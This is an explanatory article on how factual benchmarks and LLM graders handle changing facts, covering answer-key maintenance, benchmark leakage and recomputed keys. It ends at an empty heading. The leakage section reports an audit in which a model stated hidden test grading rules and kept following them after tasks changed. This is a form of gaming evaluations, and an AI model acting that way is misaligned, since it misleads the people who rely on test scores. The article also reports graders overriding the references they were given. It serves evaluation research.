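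Correcting the answer key is not enough if the test also includes outdated text. BoolQ normally supplies a passage with each question, but the figures above come from asking without it. When Jiang and colleagues included the passages, GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from +4.4 to −14.9 points, and six of the other seven models also moved towards the old answers. This isn't clearly a fault in the models, because they are partly meant to answer from the passage in a reading test. Newer models behave similarly. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), a single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had previously got right.

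Reviewers complained that the paper offered no remedy, and one doubted that its search method was practical for people who maintain tests. Jiang and colleagues answered that looking up all 798 time-sensitive items in Natural Questions had cost $49.53, or about six cents each.

### Keeping old answers with their dates

The first repair is to keep old answers instead of overwriting them. When a fact changes, the maintainer adds the new value and records the old one's start and end dates. A grader can then classify each answer as current, outdated or never correct for any chosen reference date.

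In the example of 100 questions, the older model would have 56 current answers, 24 outdated ones and 20 that were never correct. The newer model would have 80, 0 and 20. The ranking is now right, and the counts also show that the two models invent or confuse facts equally often. The older model only needs newer information, which a search could supply.

*DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) takes values and their dates from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit. Wikidata lists Cristiano Ronaldo's football clubs as Real Madrid from 2009 to 2018, Juventus from 2018 to 2021, Manchester United from 2021 to 2022 and Al-Nassr from 2023. With these dates, a grader can tell an outdated answer, such as "Juventus", from one that was never correct, such as "Lakers".

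Mousavi and colleagues asked 24 models about 130 such facts, covering national leaders, athletes' teams and the heads of organizations. GPT-4 gave 80% current answers, 13% outdated and 7% that matched nothing on the list. Bloom and OLMo 7B both gave 35% current answers, so they would have scored the same against an ordinary answer key. But 49% of Bloom's answers were outdated and 16% matched nothing on the list, compared with 36% and 29% of OLMo's.

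Mousavi and colleagues scored the models leniently in these results, asking each question in three wordings and counting the fact as current if any one of the replies was. They also retrieved the values for these results on December 18, 2023, although some of the models came out in 2024. Dated values help only up to the day of their latest update, so if a model had correctly named somebody who took office after that day, the comparison would have classed the answer as matching nothing.

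Mousavi and colleagues also used the dates when a model's answers were true to estimate the period its training data came from. ChatGPT's most recent answers dated from 2021 and GPT-4's from 2022 and 2023, in line with the cutoffs OpenAI had published.

In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to facts that don't fit neatly into a database. Their test, evolveQA, has 922 questions drawn from Amazon and Microsoft announcements about cloud services and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. They built a separate answer key for each knowledge cutoff, using only documents published before it, so no model lost points for missing changes published after its cutoff. The grader compared each response with the earlier answers as well as the latest one and marked it current, outdated or incorrect. In a human check, the grader was 96% accurate.

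All 12 models also answered a control set of questions about stable facts from the same sources. Accuracy was usually lower on the changing facts. The largest gap was 31 points, for Claude 3 Haiku on the outbreak reports (60.7% on stable facts and 29.4% on changing ones). One exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which did slightly better on Microsoft's changing facts than on its stable ones, though it scored under 18% on both. Between 23% and 55% of answers were outdated, depending on the model and the source.

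Some answers may be wrongly labeled as outdated. Nakshatri and colleagues note that new information sometimes adds to the old without replacing it. In their example, a question about how Amazon's search service Kendra obtains information about users has several answers that all remain valid. Checking against a list of old values also makes chance matches more likely. The number of Amazon regions offering Kendra went from 4 to 5 to 7, so a model that outputs 5 by chance would appear to have outdated knowledge.

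### Unchanged facts as a control

A control set works best when its questions differ from the others only in that their answers haven't changed. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) draws such questions from an unusually good source, Vietnam's administrative reform of July 1, 2025. The reform reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts and merged most of its communes, but left some units as they were. The test has 7,995 questions with answers from official tables. It also records the old answer for nearly all the questions whose answers changed, and uses questions about the unchanged units as controls.

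Seven small models that didn't know about the reform correctly answered 73–91% of the questions about fully unchanged communes. Where both the commune and its province had changed, they got at most 1% right, and 88–95% of their answers came from the old map. Phan and Nguyen caution that a model can answer the questions about unchanged communes correctly by repeating the name in the question, so a high score on them doesn't show knowledge of Vietnamese geography. The high scores still make it unlikely that the models failed on the changed communes because they couldn't handle such questions in general.

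The controls also reveal the opposite mistake. When a question mentioned the reform or a recent date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began placing unchanged communes in neighboring provinces, and their accuracy on those communes fell by 18 to 21 points. Without the controls, a tester would have seen only the improvement on the changed communes.

For short answers, Phan and Nguyen add a category for responses that name both the old and the new province. This category matters a great deal for Claude Fable 5.1, which often gave the old province and then mentioned the change. Only 2% of its answers to plain questions about merged provinces gave the new province alone, but 86% mentioned the new province. A matching rule that accepts any answer containing the new name would give a very different score from one that requires the new name alone.

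A model may give an outdated answer even when it knows the newer fact. At least 20 of the 67 models that Phan and Nguyen tested knew about the reform, in that they placed at least half of the affected communes correctly when the question mentioned it. Yet 14 of these 20 answered plain questions with only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question brought six models to 100%. The outdated answers may be partly due to the old addresses in the questions, which some models could reasonably have taken as a request for the old province.

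*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied the same behavior in four smaller open models, using 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata. In some cases, a model favored the older name even though it could produce the newer one. Automatic methods for spotting these cases did little better than chance. To tell whether a model lacks the newer answer or just favors the older one, a tester therefore has to ask again with a date in the question.

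### When the key leaks into training data

Public answer keys can end up in the training data of later models. A model that has memorized an entry can then score a point without knowing the fact, and if the entry is outdated, it scores the point for a wrong answer. Leakage of an outdated key therefore raises R, the share of undeserved credit. It can also make a new model's knowledge look old, which a tester who relies on the key will see as an improvement.

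*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured leakage in four base models, which are models that haven't yet been trained to act as assistants, on 20 tests. After each model answered a question, the researchers let it keep writing and checked whether it reproduced other questions from the same test together with their answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, its average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last among the four.

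That adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model might have answered some of the leaked questions correctly anyway. The evidence that factual tests have leaked is also much weaker. TriviaQA is the only one of the five tests from Jiang and colleagues' study on the list, and no model reproduced more than 0.3% of it. But the check counted only complete matches of question and answer, so it would miss an answer that a model had memorized in different words.

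*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker in which Kimi K3.1 attempted a set of computer tasks. In 23% of its attempts, the model stated grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. When the auditors changed a task so that it contradicted such a rule, the model still followed the old one. A model that has memorized an outdated reference answer might likewise keep giving it after the fact has changed.

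One way to look for memorized answers is to correct the key and mark the same responses again. Philippov, Salman and colleagues did this in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), using a test in which models choose the meaning of a word in a sentence. Expert lexicographers changed 211 of the test's labels. On these items, a model that had memorized the old labels would lose points, and one that had chosen the right meaning would gain them. Some gain would be expected anyway, because a panel of models helped choose which labels to review.

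The method is harder to interpret for facts that change. A model with an early cutoff will also lose points when somebody updates the key, even if it has never seen the test. To check whether it has, a tester would need to ask about similar facts outside the test and see whether the model gives old answers there too. Storing dated values doesn't prevent leakage either. A model trained on the full list of those values could repeat the latest one and pass as up to date until the fact next changed, which might take years for a head of state and minutes for a share price.

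## Automatic graders with outdated knowledge of their own

Scores can be wrong even when the answer key is up to date, because many tests use a language model to compare answers with the key. If a fact changed after the grading model's own knowledge cutoff, what the model learned in training conflicts with the updated key, and it may grade by either one.

### A mayor who leaves after the grader's cutoff

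Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris on March 28, 2026. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) ask "Is Anne Hidalgo currently serving as mayor of Paris?" in *BlindToChange*, a test of whether models with web search notice recent changes. Suppose GPT-5.4 grades the replies. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* lists GPT-5.4's reported cutoff as August 31, 2025, so its training data describe Hidalgo as the mayor. The grader's verdicts depend on the answer key and on whether the grader follows it.

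| Reference answer | What the verdict follows | Verdict on "No, she left in March" | Verdict on "Yes, she is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (outdated) | Key and stored knowledge, which agree | Incorrect | Correct |
| "No" (updated) | Key | Correct | Incorrect |
| "No" (updated) | Stored knowledge | Incorrect | Correct |
| None | Stored knowledge | Incorrect | Correct |

If the grader overrides the updated key, the maintainer's work has no effect. An outdated key is harder to notice with this grader, because both contain the same error and comparing them won't expose it. With an updated key, a grader could also reject both the current answer, because it contradicts stored knowledge, and the outdated one, because it doesn't match the key. Putting today's date in the prompt might lead the grader to allow for a change of mayor, but the grader couldn't confirm one from stored knowledge.

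### Replacing correct references with false ones

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how often graders follow a reference answer that contradicts what they learned in training. They took questions from four existing sets, including 452 from the August 18, 2025 version of FreshQA, and gave each question a second, false reference answer. For the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon and one replacement is Jens Lehmann. A language model then wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference, so each question has four pairings of reference and answer.

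| Reference answer | Answer to grade | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon | Lehmann | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Correct |
| Lehmann | Buffon | Incorrect |

A grader that only compares the answer with the reference gets all four right, whoever won the award. Lee and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for the two pairings with the original reference and the two with the replacement. The difference between these accuracies is their main measure:

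accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with replaced references

Lee and colleagues replaced reference answers in two main ways. A random replacement was another answer of the same type from the same question set, so Buffon became Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. For a plausible replacement, GPT-5 wrote a mistake that a person might make, such as Lehmann for Buffon. The team dropped any plausible replacement that one of their graders accepted as the true answer, so that the reference would always conflict with the graders' stored knowledge.

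The thirteen graders were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models, all using OpenAI's grading instructions for SimpleQA. The table shows accuracy for six of them on FreshQA before and after the replacement.

| Grader | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% → 64.3% | 98.0% → 89.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% → 73.4% | 97.0% → 92.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.5% → 70.3% | 98.8% → 97.4% |
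| Qwen-3-30B | 98.1% → 69.7% | 98.9% → 97.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 97.7% → 93.9% | 98.8% → 98.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.1% | 100.0% → 99.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so 64.3% is a poor result for what is usually a simple comparison.

GPT-4o wrongly rejected answers far more often than it wrongly accepted them. With random replacements, it correctly rejected 94.0% of the answers that gave the original reference, but it accepted only 34.6% of those that matched the replacement. A grader that erred this way would often reject both replies about Hidalgo, so a model with current knowledge would lose points and an outdated one would gain few.

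GPT-5 had the opposite tendency, accepting 98.5% of the answers that matched the replacement but also 8.2% of those that gave the original reference. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B accepted 11.1% of the answers that gave the original reference. When a key is updated, the answer that the grader learned in training is the outdated one, so these errors would give credit for outdated answers.

### Evidence that stored knowledge is the cause

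Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to stored knowledge, and GPT-4o's written reasoning supports this explanation. They read 50 cases that GPT-4o had graded correctly without reasoning but incorrectly when told to reason first. In all 50, the reasoning disregarded the reference answer because of the model's stored knowledge. One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The reference answer had been changed from Shere Khan to a random replacement, Bing Russell, and the answer to grade also gave Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the matching answer wrong.

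The gap also varied roughly in line with this explanation. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person (such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*) than when it was an obscure one, perhaps because a grader has more stored knowledge that rules a famous person out. GPT-4o's accuracy fell most on SciQ, a set of science questions with stable answers, where random replacements reduced it from 98.5% to 49.8%. Within FreshQA, the gap was small for fast-changing facts and larger for stable ones. This is mildly reassuring, since fast-changing facts most often need an updated reference.

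In another experiment, Lee and colleagues used only questions where the grader's own answer differed from the original reference, and they replaced the reference with the grader's answer. On Natural Questions, the gap fell to nearly zero. They conclude that graders can follow the instructions when the reference agrees with their stored knowledge.

But this result also counts against a simple version of their explanation, in which every conflict between the reference and the grader's own answer causes errors. On these questions, the original reference conflicted with the grader's answer. Accuracy would then have been clearly lower with the original reference than with the grader's answer used as the reference, but it was about the same. Conflicts probably do the most harm when the grader firmly knows the fact or the reference is absurd.

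On FreshQA, GPT-4o also evidently followed many true references that it would not have produced itself. Its own answers differed from the original key on 200 of the 452 questions, yet it graded with 97.1% accuracy when given that key. Even if all its errors fell on those 200 questions, it graded more than 90% of them correctly. Some of the 200 may reflect differences in wording or questions that GPT-4o didn't know, so there may have been fewer than 200 direct conflicts.

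### False replacements and true updates

Unlike real updates, the replacement references in this experiment are false by design. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their question-and-reference pairs look implausible, but argue that this doesn't matter because a grader should follow the reference regardless. That is fair for testing whether graders follow instructions, but the random replacements probably greatly overstate the damage to a real test with an updated key. One of them gave the University of California 126 campuses instead of 10, whereas a new mayor is usually a politician whom the grader may already know as a candidate.

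The plausible replacements are a better guide to true updates, and they caused much smaller losses on FreshQA. But GPT-4o still rejected 20.1% of the answers that matched one. If it treated true updates the same way, it would reject about one in five current answers to the changed questions.

### What prompting fixed and didn't fix

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. This table gives the accuracy gap on FreshQA in percentage points.

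| Prompt | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SimpleQA instructions | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| Explicit order to use only the reference | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Worked examples with replaced references | 28.4 | 9.2 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 35.0 | 2.1 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 39.6 | 1.9 |

Lee and colleagues are right that none of these removes the problem. But if plausible replacements resemble real updates more closely, asking for reasoning first is worth the extra computation on questions like FreshQA's, where it cut the gap for those replacements by three quarters. On SciQ, it only cut the gap from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

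The FreshQA grading prompt in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* already tells the grader to use the supplied references and not to replace them with newer facts. This addresses a grader whose knowledge is more recent than the answer key. A grader with outdated knowledge needs the same instruction, but GPT-4o's results suggest that it won't always be enough.

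The human reviewers in that study also recorded invalid reference answers separately from the grader's mistakes. This distinction helps anyone who maintains an answer key, because editing a reference answer fixes only errors in the reference.

### Do more capable graders do better?

Lee and colleagues argue that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem, based on comparisons of models of different sizes. On Natural Questions with random replacements, for example, the gap was 28.9 points for Qwen-3-30B and 23.7 for the much smaller Qwen-3-4B. They suggest that larger models may rely more on their stored knowledge.

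That is too pessimistic about capability in general, as their own results for reasoning models show. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, with either kind of replacement. On FreshQA with random replacements, the gap was 28.4 points for the ordinary Qwen-3-30B and 3.8 for its reasoning version. Size also helped among reasoning models, since the reasoning version of the smaller Qwen-3-4B had a gap of 10.5 points. Somewhat oddly, telling GPT-4o to reason made its results with random replacements worse, so training a model to reason evidently has an effect that prompting alone doesn't.

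Even the best grader in the study, GPT-5, dates from August 2025 and is already old. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) also replaced correct references with wrong ones, but for the values that a model passes to software tools. On two of the three question sets, all four graders followed the changed references. Their acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points. These values come from the task itself, so the graders probably had no stored knowledge that contradicted the reference. The result fits Lee and colleagues' explanation, but such graders would follow an outdated reference just as readily.

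No one seems to have published a test of whether the graders of late 2026 accept true updates that contradict their training. A tester can easily check this for a particular answer key. For each reference answer that changed after the grader's cutoff, the tester submits both the new answer and the old one as if a model had given them. The grader should accept the new answer and reject the old one. Any question where it fails to do both needs a different grader or a person.

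Switching to a grader with a later cutoff makes conflicts rarer, but scores from the two graders may not be comparable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that no overall conversion restores the old results, because the ranking of some graded items changes. It recommends first running the new grader on a fixed set of material. If all scores have shifted together, the tester can adjust for the shift. If the ranking has changed, the tester has to grade the old answers again. If the new grader can no longer tell good answers from bad, it shouldn't replace the old one.

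### Grading without any key

Some testers leave out the answer key and ask the grader whether an answer is right. This saves the work of maintaining the key, but the grader then depends on its own knowledge and whatever it can infer from the answer.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured the problem with 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, a heavily researched type of solar cell. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Six systems, all built on the model Qwen3-14B, answered every question, and 20.4% of their 4,530 answers were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller models then graded the answers using the answer key, the material the systems had retrieved, or only the question and the answer.

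Simple percentage agreement is misleading here because most of the answers were wrong. A grader that rejected everything would agree with the truth on 79.6% of them. Han and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's κ (kappa), which subtracts the agreement to expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the grader assigned the same proportion of "correct" verdicts at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Without the key, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the truth on 84.9% of the answers and marked 23.0% correct. Chance agreement is 0.230 × 0.204 + 0.770 × 0.796, or about 66%. So κ is (0.849 − 0.660) / (1 − 0.660), or about 0.56, and Han and colleagues report 0.557.

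| What Claude Opus 5.5 received | Agreement | κ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 99.4% | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Retrieved material | 86.1% | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Question and answer only | 84.9% | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |

The first row is some evidence that a 2026 grader applies an answer key well, although few of these values probably contradicted its stored knowledge. Retrieved passages helped very little, mainly because many questions asked for medians, counts or trends across many papers, which a grader can't check from at most eight passages.

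The grader did worst on the most accurate of the six systems, which queried the database directly and summarized the results in prose. Without the answer key, the grader accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers and rated the system 66.4% accurate, when its true accuracy was 52.6%. Giving the grader the queries and their results helped it find mistakes such as a mean in place of a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.8% when it had the key.

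A grader's errors can also cancel out in the average, as they can with an outdated key. Given the retrieved material, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, even though it rejected a third of the correct answers. Fresh human labels on a sample can correct a biased average, but they don't change the grader's verdicts on answers outside the sample.

The two smaller graders did much worse. Without the key, Qwen3-14B had a κ of 0.087. It gave the top rank among the six systems to the one that answered from stored knowledge alone, though only 4.2% of that system's answers were correct. Qwen3-14B had also written all the answers, so it may have been marking its own errors as correct.

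The perovskite study tested numerical facts rather than changing ones. Its graders failed because they couldn't recompute the values or find them in the text, so a later cutoff would have done little to help. *RealFactBench* (2025) gives more direct evidence about the effect of time. GPT-4o checked real-world claims with 70% accuracy on items from before 2024 and 49% on more recent ones. The recent items may have been harder for other reasons, but an early cutoff would produce a drop like this.

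Suppose a test asks who holds each of 100 offices, 12 of which have changed hands since the grader's cutoff, and the grader makes no mistakes on the other 88. Without an answer key, a model that names every current office-holder scores 88, while a model with the same outdated knowledge as the grader scores 100. With an updated key, and assuming GPT-4o's acceptance rates for plausible replacements on FreshQA, the first model scores about 98 and the second about 88. An updated key therefore helps a lot even if the grader sometimes overrides it. Current documents or a record of amendments can also make up for the grader's missing knowledge, though in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), graders that had such a record overlooked more of the faults it didn't include.

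### Stable verdicts and agreement between graders

Testers often judge a grader by its consistency, such as whether it agrees with other graders or gives the same verdict when the wording changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a grader needs sensitivity as well as invariance. Sensitivity means that its verdict changes when an edit affects correctness, and invariance means that it otherwise stays the same.

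Chen and colleagues tested both properties on scientific claims that may go further than their evidence. An irrelevant edit might reorder the clauses or change the formatting. A relevant edit might extend a result from one river basin to all basins, or remove a word such as "may". Three people labelled each pair of sentences without knowing which sentence was edited, and the researchers kept the pairs on which the majority confirmed the intended effect.

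Seven graders scored the sentences on a scale, and the researchers chose a cut-off score for each grader that left its verdict unchanged by at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. With these cut-offs, invariance averaged 0.945 and sensitivity 0.319, meaning the graders changed their verdict for only about a third of the edits that should have changed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, at 0.093. Removing a hedge was the hardest change to detect, with a sensitivity of 0.210.

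*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a small grader, Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers changed an answer so that the verdict should reverse, the grader reversed it in 37.7% of the pairs. Faults in the altered answers may explain some of the failures.

Neither figure estimates how often a grader would miss an outdated fact. The edits in Chen and colleagues' study subtly change the wording, and a grader that has the answer key should detect a wrong name much more easily than a missing "may". GPT-5's results with replaced references suggest this too.

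Graders can agree often without responding to errors. Two graders that mark every answer correct will always agree, and each has perfect invariance but no sensitivity. Chen and colleagues show that neither property limits the other. Outdated knowledge can also produce agreement. Without an answer key, several graders with cutoffs in 2025 could all accept the answer that Hidalgo is still mayor of Paris, and a majority vote would confirm the mistake. Disagreement is more informative if the graders have different cutoffs, because it can point to questions whose answers have recently changed.

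## Answer keys that are recomputed instead of stored

FreshQA's maintainers look up changed answers by hand. A program can do this if the answers come from a source it can read, such as a news feed or a database. Some test designers have the program write new questions about recent events, while others keep the same questions and have it look up the answers again. Both methods produce a current key, but only the second lets testers see what happens when the answer to a particular question changes.

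### New questions from recent changes

*LiveSearchBench* (2025) builds its questions from Wikidata, the database behind DyKnow. A program compares two dated copies of the database and collects every statement that is new or has a new value. It drops ambiguous and contradictory statements and turns some of the rest into questions at three levels of difficulty. The easiest questions ask for a single fact, such as the country that will host the ICLR 2026 conference (Brazil). Harder questions combine several conditions, and the hardest also replace a name with a vaguer description, such as "a Saudi Arabian club" for Al-Nassr. The program keeps a question only if the matching database query returns exactly one answer.

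One set of 300 questions came from changes between September and December 2021, and another 300 came from changes between May and August 2025. Without search, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 20.9% across the three levels on the older set and 7.0% on the newer one. With a standard retrieval method, it averaged 52.8% on the older set and 26.6% on the newer one. The drop with retrieval is more surprising, because retrieval is supposed to supply what the model doesn't know.

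*LiveSearchBench* attributes most of the gap to the newness of the facts, but acknowledges that the 2025 questions may happen to be harder. Its single-fact questions from 2025 often concern obscure people or things that search engines cover poorly, so the scores partly measure obscurity. A later version, *An Automated Pipeline for Provably Retrieval-Dependent Benchmark Construction over Dynamic Knowledge*, tests models, including leading commercial ones, on 1,000 questions and also reports a pronounced gap on new facts.

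Volunteers often add old facts to Wikidata, so a newly added statement can also describe something that isn't recent. One example of a medium-difficulty question is which footballer has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al-Nassr. Cristiano Ronaldo had done so by 2023, so a model trained in 2024 wouldn't need to search for the answer.

OKBench, a test from Li and colleagues, collects the past 24 hours' news articles from outlets such as CNN, Reuters and Al Jazeera. GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions about each article, then checks them and discards unclear ones. The run for March 22, 2025 produced 2,350 questions and cost $4.21. Human reviewers judged 92% of 200 questions clear and found that every reference answer in a separate sample matched its article.

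The instructions for writing OKBench questions require an "as of" date where the answer might change. One question asks what share of GDP the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had announced for defense as of February 26, 2025 (2.5%). But some questions don't depend on the news. Li and colleagues' sample questions include one about the year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed (1957). Such questions may help explain why the largest Gemma 3 model got 54% right without seeing any articles, when guessing would give 25%.

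*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) does more to exclude questions that a model can answer from memory. GPT-5.1 writes each question from several articles about one event and is instructed to avoid anything answerable with knowledge from before January 2025. Without internet access, GPT-5.2 scored 21.5% on this test, compared with 72.2% on FreshQA. Some of its correct answers were educated guesses. For example, when asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, several leading models inferred that it was the CIA because of the agency's history of covert operations.

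This extra care raises the cost to roughly $700 for a release of about 1,100 questions, or 63 cents per question, compared with about a fifth of a cent for OKBench. Even so, a human reviewer rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed every automatic check, and a second reviewer rejected 19% of a sample of 100.

GPT-5.1 also had to avoid questions whose answers might change later. The test therefore measures knowledge of recent facts rather than changing ones. As in Cheng and colleagues' search test, a model rarely has to recognize that an older page is out of date. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this choice, which makes marking easier, and are working on a separate test whose answers change as events unfold.

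### Fixed questions with a stored query

The alternative is to store a query with each question and run it again whenever someone needs the answer. *PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) does this for 6,172 questions, such as who coaches the team that Ronaldo currently plays for. If Ronaldo changes clubs or the club changes its coach, the same Wikidata query returns the new name without anyone editing the question. Meem and colleagues planned to run the queries automatically every quarter. They warned that Wikidata sometimes lags behind events, so a freshly computed answer can already be outdated.

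*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to finance, where many answers change every day. Each question has a text, a short program that computes the answer, and a matching rule, all of which stay fixed.

The program sends a request to a commercial financial data service, selects one value from the response and formats it. For example, it might request a stock's daily prices, take the closing price for the most recent trading day and round it to two decimal places. The program contains no conditional steps, so the same data always give the same answer.

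There are three matching rules. The exact rule rounds the model's answer to the reference answer's precision and requires the two to be equal. The approximate rule also accepts small differences in precision or value, and the semantic rule accepts text with the same meaning. All three reject an answer with the wrong sign or direction.

Each question refers to time only in relative terms, such as "the most recent trading day", and software rejects any question that contains a calendar date. The date appears only in the program's request to the data service. The same question can therefore have a different correct answer each day. In the notation used earlier, the question's text fixes q, and the daily job supplies t and computes A(q, t).

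Wang and colleagues started with the data and wrote questions to fit it. Their program first called the data service and listed the values it could extract from the responses. A language model then screened these values and worded a question for each suitable one, which produced 3,320 questions. The model couldn't change which value the program extracted. In August 2026 the researchers drew 153 questions for the test, leaving out types of question that all five models in an earlier trial had answered correctly.

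Every day, a job puts the new date into the requests and reruns all the programs without involving a human or language model. It saves the results as a snapshot, which records each answer before and after rounding, the period the answer covers and the exact request. Nobody changes a snapshot afterwards, so a tester in December can still correctly mark answers from September 14.

Some questions have no answer on a given day, for instance because nobody made a large off-exchange trade in the stock. The job leaves these out of that day's set, which usually has about 110 questions, but keeps them for later. Before marking begins, the software checks that the snapshot has a valid answer for every question in the set. If one is missing or shows an error, the run stops, because the previous day's value might be outdated.

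### One question over three days

For example, one question is about how much the share price of 01022.HK, a Hong Kong stock, changed on the latest trading day, after adjusting for events such as share splits. The table shows the results in Hong Kong dollars for three snapshots in September 2026.

| Snapshot | Value before rounding | Reference answer | Would "−0.01" pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 14 | −0.01 | −0.01 | Yes |
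| September 15 | 0.005 | 0.01 | No |
| September 16 | −0.005 | −0.01 | Yes |

A model that had memorized the answer from September 14 would be wrong the next day and right again on September 16. The answers for September 14 and 16 match partly because of rounding, since the fall on September 16 was only half as large as the one on September 14. Rounding can also hide a change entirely. Another stock's opening price fell from 0.039 to 0.038 dollars, but the reference answer was 0.04 in all three snapshots.

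### How soon a copied answer fails

The service returned an answer on all three days for 109 questions. The reference answer changed at least once for 76 of these (70%) and was different every day for 56. Answers changed for all 18 questions about US shares and 45 of the 54 about Hong Kong shares, but interest rates hardly moved. Wang and colleagues chose questions whose answers they expected to change daily, so these figures don't describe financial facts in general.

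They also tested how a model would score if it repeated an earlier reference answer. The previous day's answer failed on 66 of the 109 questions on September 15 and on 68 on September 16. Each count is one lower than the number of reference answers that changed, because the matching rule accepted one old value each day. The results for the September 14 answers follow.

| September 15 | September 16 | Questions |
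|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 34 |
| Pass | Fail | 9 |
| Fail | Pass | 4 |
| Fail | Fail | 62 |

The decay model described earlier fits these results poorly if all the questions share one rate of change. Since 61% of the answers failed after one day, the model predicts that about 84% would fail after two. Only 65% did, because the set mixes prices that change almost every day with rates that can stay the same for months. Four answers also became valid again, which lowered the figure slightly.

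A leaked copy of this key would therefore be of little use the next day, which is an advantage over a fixed test. It would still reveal the answers that change slowly, and a model trained on several months of snapshots could learn which answers those are.

Wang and colleagues gave six models a general web search tool, but not the financial data service that the answer key draws on. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7%, Claude Opus 5 76.2%, Step 5 Preview and GPT-6 Astra both 74.5%, GLM-5.3 73.3% and Kimi K3 70.9%. A score near 75% on one day's set of 110 questions has a sampling error of about 8 points either way, so these differences are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

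### Comparing scores from different days

OKBench scores from different releases are hard to compare because the questions change, as they do in RealTime QA. Each question set has a signature that records its date, the model that generated it and that model's settings. Two laboratories can use the signature to confirm that they used the same set, but sets from different days can still differ in difficulty.

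If the questions stay fixed, a tester can track each one separately from day to day. Wang and colleagues did this with 85 questions and three models, marking each day's answers against that day's snapshot. They compared September 14 with September 16 because the tool for opening web pages was unavailable on September 15.

| Model | Correct on September 14 | Correct on September 16 | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
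|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 57 | 11 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 57 | 11 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 57 | 12 | 10 |

DeepSeek's score stayed at 57 out of 85, but 22 of its verdicts flipped, 11 from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong. The change in score is gains minus losses, so a tester who sees only the total would conclude that nothing had changed.

The data don't support attributing the flips to changes in the reference answers. On the 56 questions whose reference answer differed between the two dates, DeepSeek gained 11 and lost 5. On the 29 questions whose reference answer stayed the same, DeepSeek lost 6, Kimi lost 3 and GLM lost 5, and none of them gained any.

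Ordinary variation between runs should produce gains as well as losses, so something other than the answer key may have changed. Perhaps the search tool returned different pages, though Wang and colleagues don't identify a cause. They ran each model only once per date. Repeated runs on the same day would show how many flips ordinary variation causes.

The flips also limit how precisely a fixed set of questions can measure a change in score. With 22 flips among 85 questions, a change of up to about 11 points could be due to chance. With two separate sets of 85 equally hard questions, a change of up to about 14 points could be. Keeping the same questions therefore helps, but a test of this size still can't detect small improvements.

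For a fair comparison on a single date, all the models need the same questions and the same snapshot. They should also run at about the same time, because the web pages they search keep changing. *MobilityBench* (2026), a test of route planning, instead keeps the data fixed. It saves a map service's responses when the researchers build the key, then replays them to every model, so traffic and weather are the same no matter when a model is tested. This is better for comparing models' planning, but it can't show whether they cope with new information.

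### Which value counts as the latest

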